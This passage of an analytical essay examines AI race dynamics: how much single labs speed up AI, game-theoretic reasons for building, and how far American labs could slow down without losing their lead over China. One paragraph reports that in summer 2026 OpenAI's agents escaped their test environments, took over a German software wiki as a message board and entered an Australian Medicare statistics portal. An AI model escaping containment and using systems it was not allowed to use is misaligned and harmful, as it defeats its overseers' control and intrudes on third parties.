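| Christiano's own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | Christiano | AI arrives a few days earlier |
| OpenAI's release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1 to 4 weeks earlier |
| OpenAI's release of ChatGPT | Christiano's critic | 8 to 16 weeks earlier |
| DeepMind and Anthropic both stopping | Yudkowsky | About a year later |
| Anthropic as a company | Anthropic | No figure in its scaling policy or *2028* |
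| OpenAI as a company | OpenAI | No figure in its charter or 2025 framework |

The earlier rough figure of six weeks, which assumes ChatGPT came three months before an equally popular rival, is between the two estimates. None of these figures can be scaled up to a whole lab. Christiano said the best argument against people like him concerned safety researchers helping to train language models at all, and he did not put a number on that.

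The British AI company Conjecture rejects this kind of reasoning. Its *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* cites Christiano as an example of the "dangerous argument" that work on capabilities hardly matters if others will soon do something similar. Conjecture replies that the downsides are much larger than they look, and that a merely plausible argument is not enough to justify speeding AI up. This is a reasonable standard of proof for a risky decision, but it doesn't show that Christiano's estimate was too low.

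### If every lab reasons this way

Suppose four equally good labs would all reach some capability in January 2028, and nobody else would reach it until January 2029. If one of the four stops, the date does not change. Each lab can therefore truthfully say that its own effect is zero, even though the four together bring the capability forward by a year.

Christiano accused his critic of the opposite mistake. If the critic credits GPT-3, Google's decisions, better chips and ChatGPT each with a large part of the same boom, the parts can add up to far more than the whole. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids both errors by averaging a lab's effect over every order in which the labs could stop. In the example, a lab changes the date only if it is the last to stop, and then by 12 months. Each lab is last in a quarter of the orders, so its share is three months. This method divides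 responsibility among the labs but does not predict what would happen if one lab stopped tomorrow.

Anthropic recognises part of this problem. It promises to publish regular reports on its models' risks, and to admit when a model is dangerous in absolute terms even if it appears to add little to the risk from rivals' models. If Anthropic uses rivals' risks to justify going ahead, it must explain the comparison and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. When that argument plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report. These rules make it easier for outsiders to criticise the reasoning, but they do not limit the total risk.

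Even if every lab adopted the pause rule, the leader would wait only until its lead was no longer significant, and then no lab would have to wait. Anthropic says the best solution is for outside bodies to decide which developers must prove that their systems are safe.

Grace uses a simple game to show when a rival's decision to build is a good reason to build too. Two players each have ten units to lose. A player who builds AI gives up one unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. But if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both lose everything. The table shows the average result for the first player.

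| | Rival builds | Rival does not build |
|---|---|---|
| First player builds | −6 | −1 |
| First player does not build | −10 | 0 |

Each player does best by copying the other. If both expect the other to build, both build and lose six units on average, although they would lose nothing if neither did. With the same payoffs, a player should always build if the chance of disaster is below 45%, and never build if it is above 90%. Between those figures, "someone will build it" can become true because everyone believes it. Grace made up the payoffs, and real labs can disagree about the risk. A lab that puts the risk at 10% would build even if its rivals all put it at 60% and were willing to stop.

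## What would happen to the gap if American labs slowed down?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei says the American lead over China limits how far American labs can slow down. Beyond that limit, he writes, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead". In the second part of the essay, he rules out a full pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. In a passage from the same part, quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By his figures, then, they could slow down by six months to a year.

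This reasoning treats the lead like savings, with each month of slowing using up one month of lead. That is correct only if Chinese labs keep improving at their present speed while American labs slow. Suppose instead that Chinese progress slips by d months for every month that American progress slips. Then

slowdown that uses up the lead = lead ÷ (1 − d)

With a lead of 6.5 months, the limit is 6.5 months if d is zero, 8.7 if d is a quarter and 13 if d is a half. If d is one, Chinese labs slow as much as American ones and the lead never runs out. tilmanr and Schaeffer wrote on LessWrong that "how many months behind" is the wrong question, and were in effect asking people to estimate d. Their split between homegrown and American-derived capability doesn't give d directly, because the derived part includes smuggled chips and returning researchers, which China would not lose just because American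 labs slowed down.

ChinaTalk comes closest to an estimate, putting China six to seven months behind now and 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American labs at all. The larger figure builds on the Institute for Progress (IFP) estimate of how much distillation helps.

If every American lab stopped work, Chinese labs could still learn from the American models already released, so they might match today's frontier in about six and a half months. After that they would have nobody to follow. On their own, they would take 13 or 14 months to reach today's frontier, so they would not pull ahead before then. A limit of 13.5 months corresponds to a d of about a half.

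This is the favourable end of the range, because Chinese labs would keep what they had already learned. If their data, code and experience let them continue at their old speed, they would pass the American labs after six and a half months, as Amodei assumes. The upper figure also comes from a model, so it is subject to uncertainty about compute ratios and distillation. Still, it seems reasonable to conclude, as ChinaTalk does, that slowing down is more compatible with keeping the lead than many people think, and that the United States could therefore regulate without first getting an agreement with China.

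The AI Futures Project, Anton Leicht of Carnegie and Avi Parrack of the research group Forethought had already set out how the United States might pace its AI development, according to ChinaTalk. But nobody had combined that work with the estimates of Chinese dependence.

### If labs gave up some of their compute

ChinaTalk's first scenario restricts the inputs to AI development, for example by limiting the labs' compute or their use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects this to eliminate "a chunk of the US lead" but probably not all of it. The main reason is that each step up in capability takes multiplicatively more compute, so a lab that gives up a large share of its compute loses proportionally less ground.

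By IFP's figures, each doubling of compute is worth 3.25 months, so halving the American labs' compute would set them back 3.25 months. The effect on the lag depends on how much Chinese labs still gain by following. The table covers two cases, one in which following still saves them 6.5 months and one in which it still halves the lag.

| American labs' compute | Ratio to Chinese labs | Lag without following | Lag if following saves 6.5 months | Lag if following halves it |
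|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 16 | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Cut by half | 8 | 9.8 months | 3.3 months | 4.9 months |
| Cut by three-quarters | 4 | 6.5 months | None | 3.3 months |

The last column is probably closer to the truth, because a student that is almost as good as its teacher has less to copy. If so, American labs could give up three-quarters of their compute and still be about three months ahead.

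But the table describes a one-off cut, after which American compute grows as fast as before. A cap at a fixed number of chips would be much stricter. If American research compute stood still while Chinese labs' compute grew 3.3-fold a year, as the world's stock of AI chips has, the lag without following would shrink by about 5.6 months every year. In the worse of the two cases, the whole lead would be gone in 14 months. This is a pessimistic case, because Chinese labs probably can't get chips that quickly under present restrictions. Still, anyone drafting a cap would need to say whether it rises over time.

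The calculation may also understate the American loss because it treats the loss as happening once. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a lab with about 3.5 times as much compute as a rival does research about 1.9 times as fast, so research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. On that rule, a lab that halves its compute works 29% more slowly and falls another three and a half months behind its old schedule every year the cut lasts. The two methods give nearly the same loss after one year. After two years, the one-time calculation still gives 3.25 months, while the square-root rule gives seven, which is more than the present lead.

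Parrack nonetheless thinks the United States can slow down without losing its lead. He uses "pacing" to mean running research below its maximum speed, perhaps with a cap on research compute, while companies go on selling and using AI. He argues that what matters is the country's ninefold advantage in compute, rather than a few months of research. A lab with 3.5 times a Chinese rival's compute could match the rival's research speed using 29% of its own compute, provided their models were equally good. If it used 57%, it would have twice the rival's research compute and could still extend its lead while using the other 43% for safety and security.

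Parrack's numbers and ChinaTalk's don't fit together well. By IFP's conversion, a 3.5-fold compute advantage is equivalent to 5.9 months, which is almost the whole measured lag. If 3.5 is the right ratio, Chinese labs gain very little from following American ones, and d is close to zero. A supporter of pacing therefore has trouble arguing both that China depends heavily on American progress and that a modest compute advantage already explains the lag.

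Parrack also suggests that pacing might not delay labs at all, because rushing causes setbacks. Over the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments, took over a German software wiki to use as a message board and got into an Australian Medicare statistics portal, among other things. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of such activity. Parrack estimates that setbacks, including failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, delayed at least one lab by weeks to months.

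A lab that runs 10% slower for a year loses about five weeks of progress, so slowing down saves time overall if it prevents more than five weeks of stoppages. This is plausible for OpenAI in 2026. But nobody knows whether a slower OpenAI would have avoided the incidents, and better containment might have prevented them without a slowdown.

Parrack's argument about theft is stronger. A lead is of little use if a rival can steal the newest model, and he cites a 2024 RAND report to support his view that American labs are not on track to withstand an attack by a state. If he is right, time spent securing the weights could protect more of the lead than it uses up. Security was one of the two main reasons Amodei gave for postponing Anthropic's next training run.

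### If labs kept building but released later

In ChinaTalk's second scenario, development continues as before, but American labs must hold finished models longer to test them. Chinese labs would then wait longer for new models to learn from, so the balance might hardly change.

Suppose an American lab finishes a model on 1 January. Normally it would release the model on 1 March, and a Chinese lab would match it in mid-September. Suppose the American lab instead delays the release by six months, to 1 September.

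| Case | Chinese lab matches it | Lag counted from release | Lag counted from completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal release | Mid-September | 6.5 months | 8.5 months |
| Extra hold, Chinese date unchanged | Mid-September | 0.5 months | 8.5 months |
| Extra hold, Chinese date slips three months | Mid-December | 3.5 months | 11.5 months |
| Extra hold, Chinese date slips six months | Mid-March | 6.5 months | 14.5 months |

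The true gap, counted from completion, doesn't shrink in any of these cases, which is why ChinaTalk expects longer holds to sustain and perhaps widen it. The 14.5 months in the last row is probably too optimistic, because ChinaTalk thinks China would be about that far behind with no American help at all, and Chinese labs would still have older American models to learn from.

The scenario in the second row would cause political trouble. Anyone comparing release dates would conclude that China had cut the American lead from six and a half months to two weeks, although American labs were as far ahead as before. Customers would also notice, since a Chinese model as good as the new American one would come out two weeks later, perhaps at a much lower price. ChinaTalk expects American labs to lose some revenue but doubts that it would necessarily go to Chinese labs. If American labs lost enough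 to cut their spending on compute, the true gap would start to shrink.

The two policies could also be combined. On these numbers, a hold that set Chinese labs back by three months would roughly make up for halving American compute. But a longer hold would not reduce the risks of using an unreleased model inside the company, which worry Amodei most when the model is helping to build its successor.

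### How Chinese labs might respond

Estimates of d come from years when Chinese companies could copy cheaply, and the companies may behave differently when there is less to copy. A company that can't learn from a new Claude has more reason to pay for its own experiments. ByteDance has already chosen to give up distillation.

ChinaTalk doubts that this would close much of the gap, since labs with little compute can run fewer experiments. Qian adds that China's leading labs are small, with DeepSeek having about a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025. She also thinks researchers are unlikely to return suddenly from America, because 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. These are good reasons to expect little change during a six-month slowdown, but they are weaker for the "extra year or two" that Amodei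 would like, which is long enough to hire people and change a research programme.

Another objection is that American companies may already have withdrawn most of their help to Chinese labs. If the new safeguards against distillation work as well as Anthropic's early evidence suggests, a slowdown would take little more away from those labs, and their speed would depend mostly on their own work. That would bring d close to zero, the value Amodei implicitly assumes.

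ChinaTalk gives several reasons to think the help continues. Chinese resellers known as "transfer stations" offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some also sell their customers' prompts and Claude's answers as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved dramatically after training on the reconstructions. A developer who uses Claude for programming can also see most of the actions it takes, even when its reasoning is hidden.

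It may not matter much for pacing which side is right about the safeguards. If they fail, the lead stays near six and a half months, but Chinese labs still depend on American progress. If they work, that dependence disappears and the lead should grow towards 13 or 14 months. Either way, how fast Chinese labs can advance on their own determines the earliest date they could pass American labs that had stopped advancing. It would be a mistake to count on both a 13-month lead and Chinese labs slowing down whenever American labs do.

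In late 2026, however, the safeguards were too new to have lengthened the lead, so a slowdown that began then would have started from the shorter lead.

### When AI does much of the research

 

A more serious objection concerns AI that speeds up AI research. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at twice the old rate in the autumn of 2026. At that pace, a one-month pause gives up as much progress as two months used to bring.

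Suppose a lab's speed doubles once its models pass some threshold, and American labs are three months from it while Chinese labs are nine and a half months from it. If nobody slows down, the United States is 13 months ahead after a year, measured in progress at the original speed. If all the American labs stop for nine months and Chinese labs carry on, China passes the threshold first and is five months ahead after a year, a change of 18 months.

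The example assumes that Chinese labs are unaffected and that the threshold is close, and changing either assumption weakens it. If only American labs have sped up so far, they could return to their old pace without losing any of their current lead. It is hard to check whether only American labs have sped up, because nobody has published a measurement like METR's for a Chinese lab.

Amodei's proposed speed limit targets the same loop. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a newly trained frontier model for research on more capable models. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Freedom Bunker, which notes that the law would bind only American labs.

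Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait for each generation of Claude absurdly short. He supposes that six more generations might be enough to reach dangerous capabilities, which would mean 84 days of waiting. Six 90-day waits would total about 18 months, far more than the lead over China.

But the lab keeps making progress while it waits, because its previous model goes on helping with research. If each new model makes research 15% faster, a 90-day wait sets the lab back about 12 days, and six waits set it back ten weeks. If each new model doubles the speed of research, a 90-day wait sets the lab back 45 days, and six set it back nine months. The rule would therefore delay the lab only a little while AI contributes little to research, and much more once AI speeds research up a lot. Amodei intends this, since he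 compares the rule to a control rod in a reactor, but it also means that the rule would shrink the lead fastest when losing it mattered most.

### How much room is there for error?

The true lead could plausibly be as short as four months. If it were, and Congress slowed all American labs by six months, China would end up two months ahead unless its labs slowed too. A cautious planner might assume a four-month lead and keep two months in reserve. American labs could then slow by two months if Chinese labs didn't slow at all (d = 0), or by four if Chinese labs slowed half as much (d = 0.5).

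Mistakes about the size of the gap would also take time to discover. Outsiders learn how good Chinese models are only when companies release them, and in 2025 the measured lag moved by several months between major releases. If American labs found they had lost their lead, they would then need months to train a better model.

Parrack replies that parity would not be a disaster. If China put half its compute into research and an American project matched it, the United States would have 8.5 units of compute left for using AI and China would have half a unit, a ratio of 17 to one. If four American labs each matched China's research compute, the ratio would still be 14 to one. That many extra AI workers would help with defence and the economy, but they might not help much against a Chinese system that could do something no American system could.

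Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies could not. If four labs split the American total evenly, each would have only 2.25 times as much compute as a single Chinese project with all of China's. By the square-root rule, each lab would do research about one and a half times as fast as the Chinese project.

### One lab or all of them

Most of this section concerns a slowdown by every American lab. If only one lab slows, the others limit how much of its lead the country loses. For example, if Anthropic is two months ahead of the next American lab and eight months ahead of China, and nobody else changes speed, a slowdown by Anthropic can reduce the American lead by at most two months.

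| Length of the slowdown | American lead if Anthropic slows alone | American lead if all American labs slow |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Four months | 6 months | 4 months |
| Nine months | 6 months | China leads by 1 month |

However long Anthropic stopped, it could not set the United States back by more than two months, so fear of China is a poor reason for a single lab to keep going. Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week postponement "very substantial", which is fair as far as Anthropic's own position goes. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was putting off its next training run. According to a Reuters report cited by Freedom Bunker, Amodei has also said that Anthropic probably lost much of a lead of several months by holding back the Mythos models.

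A slowdown by all the labs is harder to arrange. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support, and he now wants legislation. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video start-up Argil, objects that the plan discusses at length how to control AI but not how to control the officials who would hold the kill switch. President Trump is also unsympathetic, arguing that the United States must not lose its lead because "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*).

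If China also agreed to slow down, d would be close to one and the size of the lead would matter much less. Global coordination is the third step of Amodei's plan, and he says it must take seriously how hard it is to check whether governments comply.

### How large a lead would be enough?

Several people in Washington told Qian that the United States should tighten export controls and stop distillation so that it would be further ahead and more comfortable with pacing, but none of them seemed able to say how far ahead would be enough. She inferred from American policies towards Chinese AI that their implicit answer was "the larger, the better". Amodei's essay is no more specific, since he wants the lead to be "as large as possible".

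The formula gives a rough answer that depends on the inputs chosen. Amodei would like one or two extra years. If d is a half, the United States would need a lead of six to 12 months to gain that time, and would have none of it left at the end. If d is zero, it would need 12 to 24 months, which is the lead that Anthropic hopes better chip controls and an end to distillation could secure. Today's lead is enough for only one extra year, and only if Chinese labs depend on American ones about as much as ChinaTalk thinks.

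How the United States tries to lengthen its lead also matters. Chip controls slow China without speeding up American labs. Mowshowitz supports three bills of that kind, though he also agrees with Amodei that the United States is already far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. The other way to lengthen the lead is to develop American AI faster, including through recursive self-improvement, which pacing is supposed to restrain.

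Measuring the gap in months would also not settle what the lead is for. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities it needs to lead in, for how long, and how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination. Qian thinks the fear of losing to China is more a psychological problem than a matter of capabilities. Unless people address that anxiety, she expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI.
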